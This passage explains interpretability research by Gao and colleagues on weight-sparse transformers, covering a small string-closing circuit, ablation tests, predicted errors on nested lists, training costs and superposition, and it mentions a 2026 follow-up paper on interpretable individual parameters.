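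The circuit for closing a string needs only two feed-forward neurons and one attention head, with nine connections in total. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

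Across the tasks, the model performed well when only the circuit worked normally, and badly when the researchers disabled the circuit and left everything else in place. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, unlike a winning ticket, which the full network may not depend on. Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list dilutes the signal. As predicted, long lists caused errors, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

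The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The training method also leaves many neurons dead.

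On more complex tasks, features were still spread over several neurons, each of which also did other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were still too narrow to give every feature its own neuron. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary models it tested.
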